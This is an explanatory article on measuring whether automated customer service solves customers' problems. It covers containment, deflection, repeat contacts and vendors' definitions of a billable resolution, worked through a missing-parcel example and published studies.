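# Measuring whether automated customer service actually improves outcomes

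## What companies automate in customer service and what they count

Customer service is the work of giving a company's customers and potential customers information and resolving their problems. Large companies do most of it in contact centres, where employees or contractors answer calls, chats and emails. The industry calls these people agents, but that word now also means a kind of software, so *support worker* is clearer. *The Modern Call Center* (Aksin, Armony and Mehrotra, 2007), a review of research on running such centres, puts staff costs at 60–80% of the operating budget. It also notes that companies increasingly expect managers to deliver both low cost and high quality, two aims that can conflict.

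Automation appeals to companies because it seems to serve both aims. Software answers at any hour and costs cents where a phone call costs dollars. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, surveyed 199 service leaders in April and May 2026 and found that AI spending had risen 38% while overall service budgets had risen 2%.

Judging what spending on automation achieves requires distinguishing contacts from problems. A *contact* is one call, chat or message exchange between a customer and a company. A *problem* is what the customer needs settled, and it may take several contacts. Much of the confusion about whether automation works comes from counting contacts and then making claims about problems.

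### The forms of automation

The phone menu, which the industry calls interactive voice response or IVR, is the oldest form of automated customer service still in wide use. A recorded voice offers choices, and the caller presses keys or speaks. The menu can handle a simple request, such as reading out a balance, and it sorts the remaining callers. *Dynamic Skill-Based Routing for Call Centers with Transfers* (Ata and Kaşıkaralar, 2026) describes how a program called the automatic call distributor then puts each caller in a queue for workers with matching skills. If the sorting goes wrong, the worker who picks up has to transfer the call. Phone self-service, most of it touchtone menus, accounted for 9% of inbound contacts at US centres at the end of 2024, against 62% for live phone calls, according to *The Great Contact Center Standoff*, an article in Contact Center Pipeline by Steve Morrell,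 whose firm ContactBabel surveys the industry every year.

Web self-service covers help pages, order tracking and account pages, where customers look up information and fill in forms themselves. Morrell writes in Smart Customer Service (*What Businesses Actually Think CX Technology Does to Customer Experience*) that an automated session costs a fortieth to a hundredth as much as a live call, which explains why companies steer customers to self-service. ContactBabel reports in *The 2026 US Contact Center Decision-Makers' Guide* that 25% of callers had already tried and failed to solve their issue through web self-service.

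A rule-based chatbot matches a keyword or button press to an answer someone wrote in advance, and it can't answer anything else. At the end of 2024, 39% of US web chats used some form of automation, up from 15% in 2019, though Morrell suspects that most of the bots are still rule-based. In ContactBabel's 2026 guide, 18% of chats ran from start to finish without a person, up from 6% in 2020.

Newer systems run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, and companies use them in two ways. An *AI assistant* helps the support worker. It follows the conversation, suggests a reply or finds the relevant policy, and often drafts the notes afterwards. The worker decides what to send, and the customer may never notice the software. An *AI agent* talks to the customer directly, in free text or speech, and can take actions such as issuing a refund or changing an address.

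Surveys disagree about how common these two uses are, partly because they reach different people. Execs In The Know, a network of customer service executives, polled 87 leaders, mostly at North American companies, for *CX Leaders Trends & Insights* (2026). In late 2025, 67% of them used AI in their contact centres. Of those, 73% used it to assist workers and 58% to deal with customers directly. Roland Berger, a consultancy that sells advice on such projects, surveyed more than 550 companies in Europe, Asia and the Americas between November 2025 and March 2026 for *Customer service in the age of AI* (2026). Only 54% reported using AI, down from 95% a year earlier, which the firm attributes mainly to companies now having a narrower idea of what counts as AI. Among the users, 44% had tools that assist staff, 39% had conversational self-service, and 17% had software that handles requests from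 start to finish (35% in China). The 17% figure has probably changed the most since March.

### One missing parcel

Suppose a parcel shows as delivered but has not arrived. The company is imaginary and the steps are ordinary ones.

On Monday morning the customer opens the chat window on the company's website. A rule-based chatbot takes her order number and shows that the carrier marked the order as delivered on Saturday. She already knew that, and she closes the window. The company's software logs one automated contact that ended without a support worker.

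On Monday evening she phones. An AI agent answers at once, finds the order, and suggests that she ask her neighbours and wait a few more days, since carriers sometimes mark parcels as delivered too early. The advice is reasonable and the call lasts two minutes. The software logs a second automated contact that never reached a worker. It may also log a "resolution", depending on how the vendor defines the word.

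On Friday she phones again. The AI agent has nothing new to offer and she asks for a person, so it transfers the call, a step the industry calls *escalation*. She waits 74 seconds, the US average in ContactBabel's 2026 guide. A support worker talks with her for five minutes, then puts her on hold for another minute while he opens the carrier's delivery photo, which shows somebody else's door. He orders a replacement and spends two minutes correcting and filing the claim form that an AI assistant drafted. He could have done all this on Monday. The next day she gets a text message with a request to rate the call, and she gives it five stars.

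Each contact leaves a record. According to the documentation for contact-centre software sold by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, this record can include the time a contact spent in the queue, on hold and with a worker. The software calculates most of its metrics from these records. A dashboard built from them can most easily time the states of a phone line, which do not include whether a customer's parcel arrived.

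### The measures, in three groups

The usual measures fall into three groups: speed and cost, customer opinion, and resolution. Each measure gives a figure for the parcel.

| Group | Measure | Meaning | The parcel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and cost | Handle time | Time a support worker spends on a contact, including hold and the paperwork afterwards | 8 minutes |
| | Waiting time | Time in the queue before a worker picks up | 74 seconds |
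| | Containment rate | Share of automated contacts that end without reaching a support worker | 2 of 3 |
| | Deflection | A contact with a worker that self-service avoids, or that the company assumes it avoids | 2 by assumption, 0 in fact |
| | Cost per contact | Cost of service divided by the number of contacts | $2.79 |
| Customer opinion | Customer rating | A score the customer gives after a contact, such as one to five stars or likelihood to recommend | 5 stars, for Friday only |
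| Resolution | Resolution | The problem is in fact over, whoever or whatever ended it | Yes, once the replacement arrives |
| | First-contact resolution | Share of problems that take one contact to settle | 0 of 1 |
| | Repeat contact | A further contact by the same customer about the same problem within a set period | 2, if the period is a week |

The cost figure uses prices of $7.16 for a live call and roughly 40 cents for a call that voice AI handles. Both come from *Voice AI in the Contact Centre*, an announcement by ContactBabel, which also advises technology vendors. If the chatbot session also costs 40 cents, the three contacts cost 0.40 + 0.40 + (0.40 + 7.16) = $8.36, or $2.79 each. If a worker had answered on Monday morning and opened the photo, the company would have had one contact at $7.16. The automated route therefore raises containment from zero to two-thirds and cuts the cost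 per contact by 61%, but it raises the cost of handling this problem by $1.20.

Several of these measures leave things out in ways their names do not suggest. Take handle time. Genesys, another maker of contact-centre software, gives the formula in its help entry *average handle time (AHT)*, and for inbound contacts it comes to

(talk time + hold time + after-call work) ÷ number of contacts handled.

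The total counts only support workers' time, so Monday's two contacts add nothing to it, although both took up the customer's time.

Dashboards usually report waiting time as "average speed to answer". *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026), a study of Missouri's phone line for food benefits, defines this as the waiting time of callers who do not hang up. Callers gave up on 32% of the calls that got into that line's interview queue, and the average leaves out all of those waits. The average can even improve if the most patient callers also start hanging up, because their long waits no longer count. A good dashboard therefore also shows the abandonment rate, the share of callers who hang up while queuing.

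Companies have to estimate deflection because they can't observe calls that customers didn't make. A company typically assumes that some share of its self-service sessions replaced calls, which can overstate the effect of its own software. In a survey of 3,566 customers in early 2026, Gartner (2026) found that people with a service issue were about three times as likely to use outside generative AI tools as the company's own chatbot. Customers who get their answer from an outside tool don't call either, and a company that attributes every drop in calls to its chatbot will wrongly credit the chatbot for them.

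Resolution is the hardest to record because no event on a phone line marks it. The company has to ask the customer, check the order, or wait to see whether the customer comes back. Companies do this less where automation does the answering. In the Execs In The Know survey, 85–88% of leaders tracked ratings and resolution rates for staffed channels, against 45–55% for self-service and for problems that cross several channels. Even in staffed channels, "resolved" can mean something other than that the problem was fixed. Ata and Kaşıkaralar report that 97.36% of contacts handled by workers at a large US bank were resolved with a single service, meaning that the call ended without a transfer. A customer who called again a week later about the same problem would count as two resolved calls.

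### Why the groups move apart

Speed, customer opinion and resolution often improve together. When a customer asks at midnight whether an order has shipped, software answers in seconds at almost no cost, and the customer doesn't need to contact the company again. Automated status updates are the most common use of AI in Roland Berger's survey, at 57% of the companies using it. For questions like these, a high containment rate is a good sign.

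These measures can look better when a customer gives up. If the woman with the missing parcel had written off the money on Monday evening, the company would have recorded two short, cheap, fully contained contacts, no escalation, and one repeat contact instead of two. She would probably have had no survey to answer. Morrell writes that when self-service fails, customers either call, which costs money, or leave. Only the calls show up in the contact centre's numbers.

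Conversely, a change in the mix of easy and hard problems, or *case mix*, can make a good system look bad. When software takes the quick questions, support workers are left with the slow ones, so their average handle time rises even though nobody is working more slowly. The typical US service call now takes over seven minutes, 38% longer than in 2012, and Morrell says one reason is that easy calls have moved to self-service. He also reports that companies have let calls run longer for the customer's sake, so we can't tell from the increase alone how much each cause contributed.

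Customer ratings can differ from whether the problem was resolved. A customer who gives five stars after a phone call with a helpful employee on Friday is rating only that call, so the score leaves out the failures on Monday. A customer who was correctly refused a refund may give one star even if there is nothing left to settle. Aksin and colleagues describe service quality as depending on both how long the customer waits and how much the customer values what follows, and a change in a single score could come from either.

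Different groups also track different measures. Finance departments look at cost per contact because staff make up most of the budget. Operations managers need waiting time and handle time to decide how many people should work each shift. Ata and Kaşıkaralar note that companies have traditionally run call centres as cost centres, keeping costs as low as a service target allows, such as answering 80% of calls within 20 seconds. They point out that such a target measures delay but not whether the call met the customer's need. Software vendors prefer containment, or resolutions as their own product counts them, because these figures help sell the product and in some contracts set its price.

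Service leaders track more than cost. In the Execs In The Know survey, the measure they most often said they track for AI was resolution rate (67%), followed by containment or escalation (58%), ratings (47%), handle time or speed of answer (42%) and cost per contact (38%). However, the answers don't show how each company decides that a problem is resolved.

The customer sees none of these figures. She knows how many times she had to ask, that four days passed between her first chat and the replacement order, and that the parcel eventually arrived. She also cares about being able to reach a person when the software fails. Gartner (2026) found that 87% of surveyed customers want that option wherever a company uses generative AI for service. When she uses it, the containment rate on the company's dashboard falls.

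## Counting the problems that automation solves

An invented example shows how far containment and deflection can stray from the number of problems solved.

Customers bring 10,000 problems to a company's bot, which may be a chatbot or an AI agent. The bot hands 4,000 of them to support workers. The other 6,000 conversations end without a support worker getting involved.

| What became of the problem | Problems | Share of all |
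|---|---|---|
| The bot handed it to a support worker | 4,000 | 40% |
| The bot solved it | 3,600 | 36% |
| The customer left, then came back about it | 1,500 | 15% |
| The customer left and gave up | 900 | 9% |

The company reports 60% containment, and the bot solved 36% of the problems. The two figures are linked by

share solved = containment rate × share of contained problems that the bot solved = 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36.

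The two factors are equal here by chance. The containment rate matches the share of problems solved only if every customer who left did so because their problem was solved.

Deflection also overstates how much work the bot saves staff. The company might say that the bot saved its staff 6,000 contacts. If the 1,500 customers who come back all reach a support worker, staff handle 5,500 problems and the bot has spared them 4,500 at most. That number includes the 900 people who gave up, who save the company money but get no help. Some of the 3,600 customers whose problems the bot solved would not have contacted staff without it. If a sixth of them would have found the answer on the order-tracking page, the bot replaced 3,000 contacts by solving problems, half of what the company claimed.

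A company can also raise containment without solving more problems. Suppose it removes the button for reaching a person, and 1,000 of the 4,000 customers who used to get through now leave instead. Containment rises from 60% to 70%, but the bot still solves 36%.

### How much of this a company can see

The company can easily count the 6,000 contained conversations from its logs. To find the 1,500 customers who returned, it has to link later contacts to the same person and problem, over a period it must choose. The other 4,500 did not return, and the company can't tell from the logs which 3,600 got what they needed and which 900 gave up, so it can conclude only that the bot solved at most 45% of the problems.

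Order and account records can settle part of the rest by showing whether a refund went through or a parcel arrived. For questions that leave no such record, the company can ask a random sample of customers. Suppose 200 of the quiet customers answer, and 160 of them (80%) say the problem is over. The 95% margin of error on that share is about 5.5 percentage points, so the bot solved between 3,350 and 3,850 problems, or 33.5% to 38.5% of the total. People who gave up may also be less willing to answer, which would make the estimate too high.

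### Contact, customer or problem

Most vendors' software counts conversations. Zendesk, one of the largest makers of customer service software, counts one person's visits over several channels, browsers or devices as separate interactions, according to its help article *About automated resolutions for AI agents*. If a customer asks about the same parcel on a laptop and then on a phone, Zendesk counts two interactions.

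Counting this way can raise the bot's score when it fails. Suppose the 1,500 returning customers all try the bot again and leave a second time with their problems unsolved. The bot has now contained 7,500 of 11,500 conversations, so its containment rate has risen from 60% to 65%, even though it has solved no more problems.

Counting conversations can also understate how many problems the bot solves. If a customer asks about a late parcel and a wrong bill in one chat and the bot solves both problems, that counts as only one success. Counting customers doesn't help, because a customer with one problem solved and one unsolved is neither a success nor a failure. The problem is the only unit that works, but it is the hardest to count because the company has to recognise the same person and the same topic wherever they appear.

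*What it costs when customers have to say it twice*, from Level AI, a company whose software scores customer conversations, covers 33.4 million conversations from more than 50 organisations between January and April 2026. Chat had the lowest repeat rate, at 10.9%, against 17.3% for phone and 20.7% for email. It also had the lowest first-contact resolution, so it should have produced the most follow-ups. Level AI thinks the most likely explanation is that people whose problems aren't solved in chat then phone, send an email or drop the matter, though its data can't show which. A chat team that looks for repeat contacts only in chat will miss most of these people.

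### Which problems belong in the denominator

The share of problems a bot solves depends on which customers are counted. If it solves 3,600 problems, that is 60% of the 6,000 conversations that stayed with the bot, but 36% of all 10,000 that started there. If another 5,000 customers phoned staff without ever using the bot, it solved 24% of the company's problems.

Vendors often calculate resolution rates using only "eligible" contacts, meaning those the software is supposed to handle. RG (2026) writes in *AI Customer Service Statistics for 2026* that the AI sold by his employer, Richpanel, resolves 70–80% of eligible tickets once it has been running for a while. These are routine requests such as order tracking, refunds and cancellations. If 60% of a shop's tickets are eligible, a 75% rate means the AI resolves 45% of all tickets. RG also tells readers to discount any rate given without a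 denominator.

An eligible-only rate is a fair way to judge whether the software does the job it was bought for, provided the company lists the eligible topics in advance, based on what customers ask and not on how the bot handled it. Otherwise "eligible" can come to mean the conversations the bot answered, and a bot that declines every hard question will score very well. A manager who wants to know how many customers still need staff needs a rate calculated over all conversations.

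### How vendors define a resolution

Customers who leave without saying whether their problem was solved are the hardest to classify, but many vendors now have to classify them because they charge per resolution. Under the older arrangement, vendors charge for every conversation, whether or not it solves the problem. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* lists both, at $2 for a conversation with its AI agents and $2 for a resolution by its newer Help Agent. At equal prices, a buyer is better off paying per resolution, as long as "resolution" is soundly defined.

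Fin, called Intercom until recently, sells one of the best-known AI agents for customer service. Salesforce agreed in June to buy it for about $3.6 billion (Salesforce, 2026), and the deal had closed by September, according to *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal* (Dina, 2026). Two of the three definitions below therefore now come from the same company.

| Vendor | What makes a conversation a billable resolution | Silence needed | Price |
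|---|---|---|---|
| Fin | The customer confirms that the answer helped, or leaves after an answer without asking for more | 24 hours | $0.99 |
| Zendesk | The customer asks for nothing more, and a language model judges from the text that the request was satisfied | 72 hours | Drawn from an allowance in the plan |
| Salesforce Help Agent | At least two turns, no explicitly negative final feedback, no handover to staff | 2 hours in messaging, 10 minutes by voice | $2 |

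Some smaller vendors use simpler definitions. Re:amaze's *How AI Agent Resolutions Are Counted and Billed* defines a resolution as any conversation thread that the AI handles without passing it to a person, which is the same as containment. Re:amaze would count all 6,000 in the example as resolutions.

**Confirmation by the customer** is weaker evidence than it looks, because customers can confirm only what they know at that moment. Fin accepts replies such as "Ok thanks" or "That helped" as confirmation. The woman with the missing parcel may well have thanked the AI agent on Monday evening when it advised her to wait, and that call would then have counted as a confirmed resolution. Counting only confirmations would also miss the many people who read a correct answer and close the window. A vendor paid per confirmed resolution earns the most from software that asks "did that help?" straight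 after a plausible answer, before the customer has had time to try it.

Counting a customer's silence as a resolution includes far more conversations but also produces far more mistakes. Fin says it charges $0.99 when a frustrated customer gets an answer and leaves. It does not charge if the software detects frustration and passes the customer to staff, and it cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. That cancellation does not cover someone who gives up on the chat and phones the next day.

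Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* describes a customer who asks for a person while the software is set to collect some details first. If the customer goes quiet without supplying them, the conversation still counts as resolved and Fin charges for it. But Fin earns nothing when its software asks a clarifying question and the customer doesn't reply. Under these rules, a vendor makes more money by answering immediately than by asking which of two orders the customer means, even when asking would be better service.

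Salesforce also charges when customers say nothing. Salesforce (2026) announced the Help Agent with the promise that there is no charge if the customer "walks away unhappy". But if a conversation has had more than two turns and the customer neither gives feedback nor asks for a person, Salesforce bills $2 once the time limit passes. In *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, Martin asked Prasad Raje, the Salesforce executive responsible for the product, what happens when someone closes the tab and goes to a competitor. Raje replied that "we have no visibility into why or what they do next". So Salesforce waives the charge for an unhappy customer only if she says that she is unhappy. On the phone, the ten-minute limit is also too short for a customer to discover that an answer was wrong.

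**Judgement by a language model** is meant to be more accurate than counting a customer's silence as a resolution. Since 18 May 2026, Zendesk has waited 72 hours and then had a model read the conversation. If the model finds that the request was satisfied, the conversation becomes a "verified resolution" and uses up part of the client business's allowance. If not, it becomes a "contained resolution", which is free. Atlassian, a maker of workplace software, also uses a model as judge and charges $1.00 for each resolution, according to its *Manage usage for AI agent resolutions*.

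A model can detect an answer that missed the question, which a rule based on the customer's silence cannot. But its input is only the text of the conversation. The Monday call about the parcel was polite, on topic and ended without complaint, and a careful reader might count it as resolved. The carrier's delivery photo and Friday's phone call would show whether the problem was solved, but they are not in that text. This method favours answers that look complete, and the vendor that bills for the service also runs the model.

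A buyer can test any of these rules by following up a sample of "resolved" cases. One Zendesk customer did this with 100 real tickets under an older rule and reported, in a comment on Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions*, that about 30% had not been resolved automatically. With a sample of 100, the true share could be from about 21% to 39%, and the rule has since changed. The customer suspected that slow staff replies were one cause. For automatic email replies that suggested a help article, the rule counted a ticket as resolved if the recipient clicked the link and nobody, including the company's own staff, added a reply within 72 hours. In busy seasons staff can take longer than that to answer, so a ticket still waiting for them could be counted as resolved automatically.

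The definition also affects the rate on the buyer's dashboard. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) gives the formula before and after 18 May:

- before: verified ÷ (unassisted + assisted escalations + contained + verified)
- after: (contained + verified) ÷ (unassisted + assisted escalations + contained + verified)

Unassisted conversations contain only small talk or system replies, and assisted escalations are those the bot worked on before a person took over. Under these rules, if the model judges all 10,000 problems correctly, it verifies the 3,600 solved ones and labels another 2,400 as contained. The company's "automated resolution rate" then rises from 36% to 60% on 18 May, though the bot hasn't changed. Zendesk warned customers that the rate might rise, shows verified and contained resolutions separately, and recalculated up to two years of past data to keep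 dashboard charts consistent. But a manager who compares the new dashboard with last year's slides will see an apparent improvement that comes only from the new calculation.

The rules also affect the cost of each solved problem. Suppose that all 6,000 contained customers received an answer, nobody complained in the chat, and the 1,500 who came back did so by phone. Fin would charge $0.99 for each of the 6,000 customers, which comes to $1.65 for each of the 3,600 problems actually solved. Salesforce's $2 charge would come to $3.33.

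### The rates that companies and surveys publish

These differences explain why published figures for automated service can be 14% or 70%. The 70% figure comes from Salesforce, whose AI agent has handled 4.3 million inquiries on the company's own help site and, by its count, resolved 70% of them. Visitors to that site ask about the business software they use, which is a narrower set of problems than a bank or an airline gets. If the count follows the Help Agent's billing rule, the 70% also includes people who left without saying anything more.

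The low estimate comes from Gartner, which surveyed 5,728 customers in December 2023 and found that they fully resolved only 14% of their service issues in self-service. The share was 36% even for issues they called very simple. Customers are a better source for this than logs, since they know whether the problem ended. But the survey is three years old and asked about self-service of every kind, much of it help pages and phone menus. AI agents that can issue a refund or change a booking have become more common since then, so the share is probably higher now.

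Vendors still quote the 14%, sometimes carelessly. Level AI subtracts it from a second figure it traces to Gartner, that AI deflects more than 45% of incoming queries, and describes the resulting "31-point gap" as contacts that the software handled but did not resolve. There is a real gap between deflection and resolution, but these two percentages can't be used to measure it because they have different denominators.

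### Whether self-service replaces calls

Researchers tested the assumption behind deflection figures well before AI agents existed, by following the same customers across every channel they used.

*Cost Structure, Customer Profitability, and Retention Implications of Self-Service Distribution Channels* (Campbell and Frei, 2010) tracked customers of a large US bank over 30 months to see what changed when they took up online banking. The contacts that online sessions replaced were mainly with cash machines and the automated phone line, which were already cheap. Use of branches and the call centre went up. Total transactions rose substantially, the average cost of serving a customer rose with them, and short-term profit per customer fell. Customers who used online banking were, however, more likely to stay with the bank over the next one and three years. If the bank had counted each online session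 as a saved call, it would have reported large savings while its costs were rising.

In *Does the Web Reduce Customer Service Cost?*, Kumar and Telang (2012) compared individual members' calls to a US health insurer before and after each member began using its web portal. They found that calls rose by about 14%. The portal reduced calls when the information members wanted was clear, but increased them when it was ambiguous. For example, a member who reads online that the insurer has paid part of a claim has a reason to phone and ask about the rest.

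Customers in both studies chose whether to go online, which makes it harder to separate cause from effect. People often sign up for a portal because of an event such as a new illness or a house move, and they would have called more in those months anyway. The bank study corrected for this self-selection in its analysis of which customers stayed.

Online customers stayed longer, but not necessarily because the service was good. Buell, Campbell and Frei (2010), in *Are Self-Service Customers Satisfied or Stuck?*, followed 26,924 customers of a national retail bank for a year, recording which channels they used, how satisfied they were and whether they left. Customers who did more of their banking through self-service were no more satisfied than those who dealt with staff face to face, and in some channels they were less satisfied. They were still less likely to leave if they relied on channels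 that are troublesome to give up. Someone with a dozen regular payments set up on one bank's website, for example, would have to set them up again at another. Where leaving was easy, heavy users of self-service left more often. A company therefore can't conclude that its bot solves customers' problems because they stay, especially if switching is a nuisance.

The size of these effects probably doesn't carry over to AI agents. The insurer's portal could show a member that a claim was partly paid, but an AI agent can also explain why and start an appeal, which might prevent the calls that the portal prompted. The agent might also attract questions that customers wouldn't have bothered to phone about. A company can find out whether total contacts rise or fall by counting contacts per customer, across all channels, for customers who have the AI agent and for similar customers who don't.

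## Measuring repeat contacts

A company that can follow its customers across channels can also see who contacts it again about the same problem, which probably means the earlier contact didn't solve it. Companies and researchers use this sign more than any other behaviour to detect unsolved problems, mainly because they can check it for nearly every customer. On Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site, customers rated only about 15% of chats in one trial (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI in Action*) and 17% in a later one (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*), but the company could check every chat for a return. Alibaba treats a return within three days as evidence that it didn't resolve the issue.

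To count repeat contacts, which researchers often call *retrials*, a company has to decide how to recognise a returning customer, what counts as the same problem, and how long after the first contact another one still counts as a repeat.

### Recognising the customer and the problem

A customer who chats without logging in and later calls from her partner's phone looks like two people. Phone data are often worse. Most call-centre data sets lack the caller's identity or keep it inaccessible, according to Ding, Koole and van der Mei (2015), in *On the estimation of the true demand in call centers*, so a manager can't tell a new problem from an old one. They divide calls into *fresh* calls, *redials* by people who hung up in the queue, and *reconnects* by people who had already spoken to a worker:

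total calls = fresh calls + p × abandoned calls + q × answered calls

Here p is the chance that someone who hung up redials, and q is the chance that someone who got through calls again. The phone system counts abandoned and answered calls each day. Ding and colleagues show that these counts aren't enough to estimate p, q and the number of fresh calls all at once, but a company that knows one of the three can estimate the other two fairly accurately. It could estimate q by having workers poll callers for a day.

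Counting new calls, redials and repeat calls together can mislead a company. In one simulation, about 3,700 people a day call with a new problem, half of those who hang up in the queue redial, and a fifth of those who get through call again. With 20 workers, callers abandon 49% of calls in the queue, and the centre receives 5,669 calls a day. With 40 workers, they abandon fewer than 1%, and the centre receives 4,628. Total calls fall by 18% even though customers have as many new problems as before. A company that hires staff in the month it launches a bot could see a similar drop and wrongly credit the bot.

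Transfers can inflate the count if the software opens a new record whenever a call moves to another worker, because one call can then look like a contact and an immediate repeat. Ata and Kaşıkaralar report that transfers were rare in their bank data, but they cite a study of a similar bank where individual workers transferred between 3.8% and 36.9% of calls of one type.

Deciding whether two contacts concern the same problem is harder. Hu, Allon and Bassamboo (2022), in *Understanding Customer Retrials in Call Centers*, studied a call centre whose callers asked about loans, insurance and securities. When the request was recorded, they counted a call as a repeat if the customer's previous call had made the same request, such as releasing a blocked password. They left out labels such as "general information", which are too vague to match. Even with precise labels, this method can count a customer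 who calls about two separate loans as a repeat caller, and miss one whose complaint about a fee is filed under "fees" on Monday and "complaints" on Thursday.

For calls without a recorded request, one method identifies repeats from how often each customer usually calls. One customer left gaps of 18 days and then 3.2 days between calls, and later phoned again after about five hours. The method flags a call as a repeat when the customer's calling rate suddenly jumps like this. It then tests how long the rate stays unusually high after a call, which was two days for this customer and one day for another. Checked against nearly 1.5 million calls with known requests, the method was right 82% of the time. That is accurate enough to study what drives repeat calls in general, but not to judge a single worker.

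### Choosing the period and waiting for it to end

Suppose that of the 6,000 customers whose conversations the bot contained, 1,000 come back within three days, 1,300 within seven and 1,500 within 30. The repeat rate is then 16.7% over three days, 21.7% over seven and 25% over 30, so a reported rate is hard to interpret without its period.

The right period for counting repeat contacts depends on how long customers take to find out that an answer didn't work. A failed password reset is obvious within minutes, but a customer waiting for a refund may not know for a week or more. A longer period catches more of these slow failures, but it also picks up unrelated contacts with the same label. Ni and colleagues also count returns within ten minutes, as a sign that something interrupted the conversation.

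In Ni and colleagues' data, 38% of chats led to another contact about the same issue within three days. In Wang and colleagues' data, 43% did so within seven. Both rates cover chats that reached a support worker after a chatbot had failed to settle the issue, so they exclude the easiest problems. We can't use the difference between them to estimate how many customers return between the third day and the seventh, because the two trials covered different months and workers, and Ni and colleagues looked only at after-sales issues such as refunds and exchanges. Level AI reports lower repeat rates, from 11% to 21% depending on the channel, but doesn't say what period it used, so we can't compare them with Alibaba's.

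These rates are also shares of chats, and the share of customers with an unsolved problem can be much lower. If nine customers each need one chat and the tenth needs six, five of the 15 chats lead to another, a rate of 33%, but only one customer in ten has to come back.

A longer period can also change how much better a new system looks. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, describe a test at the technology company T-Tech, which randomly assigned customers with questions about its referral programme to an older scripted bot or a new AI agent. These are the shares of conversations followed by another contact:

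| Period | Old bot | New AI agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 25.6% | 21.9% | 3.7 points |
| 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% | 5.2 points |
| Five days | 42.7% | 39.8% | 2.9 points |

The new agent did better over every period, but its lead shrank by almost half between the second day and the fifth. In those three days, the repeat rate rose by 8.6 points for the old bot and 10.9 points for the new agent. Each group had more than 17,000 conversations, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. The new agent seems to have delayed some repeat contacts without preventing them, as an AI agent does when it tells a customer to wait for a parcel that isn't coming. The main text of the paper gives the 48-hour figures, and an appendix gives the figures for all three periods. A company running such a test should choose its main period before seeing any results.

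The repeat rate should also be calculated only after the follow-up period has ended for every conversation. Suppose the bot contains 200 conversations a day and a manager reports the seven-day repeat rate every Sunday night for the week just finished. Monday's customers have had six days to come back, and Sunday's have had none. If returns are spread evenly between the dates in the example, the report shows 13%, but a week later the rate for the same conversations is 21.7%. On a chart that includes the current week, the latest figure will nearly always look like an improvement. The simplest solution is to leave out any conversation less than seven days old.

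### When the repeat rate misleads

The repeat-contact rate understates unsolved problems because customers who give up don't come back. In the example, customers returned within 30 days about 1,500 of the 6,000 contained problems, or 25%. Another 900 customers gave up, so the bot actually failed to solve 2,400 problems, or 40%. If 300 of those who returned had given up too, the repeat rate would have fallen to 20% with no more problems solved. This bias is probably smaller where customers can't go elsewhere. A taxpayer has to deal with the tax authority eventually, while someone with a missing parcel can use another shop.

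A team that looks only at its own channel misses customers who come back through another. Suppose 900 of the 1,500 returning customers phone and 600 go back to the chat. The chat team will find a repeat rate of 10%. The UK tax authority, HMRC, had the same problem on a larger scale. About a third of its calls in 2023–24 ended after a recorded message that pointed callers to other services, according to *Customer service* (2024), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. HMRC couldn't follow customers across channels, so it didn't know whether those callers solved their problem online. It had started to check whether users of some online services later phoned. In a 2022 survey, 69% of the individuals who had used both phone and online channels said they had phoned because they couldn't resolve the issue online.

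Some repeat contacts are a normal part of good service. Ding and colleagues point out that customers call again to check on a request as well as when a solution fails. A worker who says "call me if it isn't there by Friday" has given useful advice that may lead to another call. The company can read a random sample of repeat contacts to estimate how many are of this kind. If many customers are only checking on progress, it can send them updates.

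A company can also lower its repeat rate by making contact harder. In 2023 HMRC closed its helpline for self-assessment tax returns for three months. It expected its reported phone performance to improve because there would be fewer call attempts and it could move staff to other work. HMRC also cuts off callers who have waited 70 minutes. It did this to 43,690 calls in the first 11 months of 2023–24, compared with 6,875 in all of 2022–23. A repeat rate based only on answered calls leaves out customers who try again and can't get through, so a company should count every attempt, including abandoned calls and returns to the bot.

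Data from Level AI suggest that blocking repeat contacts wouldn't make customers happier. The vendor's software scores satisfaction from the text of conversations, and repeat contacts scored 11.2% lower than first contacts. But when Level AI compared contacts with the same outcome and similar effort for the customer, repeat contacts scored slightly better. It concludes that they cluster around the hardest problems and are a symptom of them. Level AI sells tools for finding such problems, but its conclusion makes the headline 11.2% figure less dramatic, which is a reason to take the conclusion seriously.

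### Why customers call again

Both the quality and the speed of service affect whether customers call again. To separate these effects, Hu and colleagues modelled how callers decide whether to hang up while waiting, and whether to try again after the call or after hanging up. The call centre they studied moved waiting callers through queues for three groups of workers in turn. The groups differed in quality, so the researchers had variation in both speed and quality.

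They found that good service and a quick answer both reduce repeat calls, but that private customers were more sensitive to quality and less sensitive to speed than business customers. A call centre can use this difference to reduce repeats without simply spending more. One proposal reassigns existing groups of workers to different kinds of customer, and the other changes the staffing mix by hiring cheaper workers of ordinary quality. In the model, these designs raise *customer surplus*, the value customers get from the service minus what it costs them, by up to 14.4% for business customers and 14.9% for private ones. These gains are predictions, because no call centre had tried the designs.

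The finding matters for automation because software nearly always responds faster than people do. If customers judge a bot's answers the way these callers judged human workers' answers, more private customers than business customers will contact the company again after an instant but poor answer. A company that serves both should therefore report their repeat rates separately.

### Contacts caused by an earlier failure

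Repeat contacts are part of a wider category called *failure demand*, which covers every contact customers make because any part of the company left something undone or did it badly. The consultant John Seddon developed the idea while studying calls to call centres, according to an Open University course. All three contacts about the missing parcel were failure demand, because the carrier had left it at the wrong door, but only two were repeat contacts. Even if a perfect bot had settled the problem on Monday morning, the company would still have paid for a contact that a correct delivery would have prevented.

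A company can measure failure demand by asking its staff. *Decision Support Framework for Mitigating Failure Demand in Healthcare* (Timonen, Kozlova and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-week study of five Finnish health centres in June 2024. After each call, staff noted on a form whether it was failure demand and, if so, of what type. On average, 42% of calls were failure demand, with a range from 18% to 63% between centres. The largest categories were requests for advice (30% of failure demand), appointments (19%) and contact problems (15%). The most common single type was a missed callback, where the patient didn't pick up when the centre phoned back and then had to call and queue again. Some patients also used several channels at once for the same issue, so staff spent time following up on problems that a colleague had already settled.

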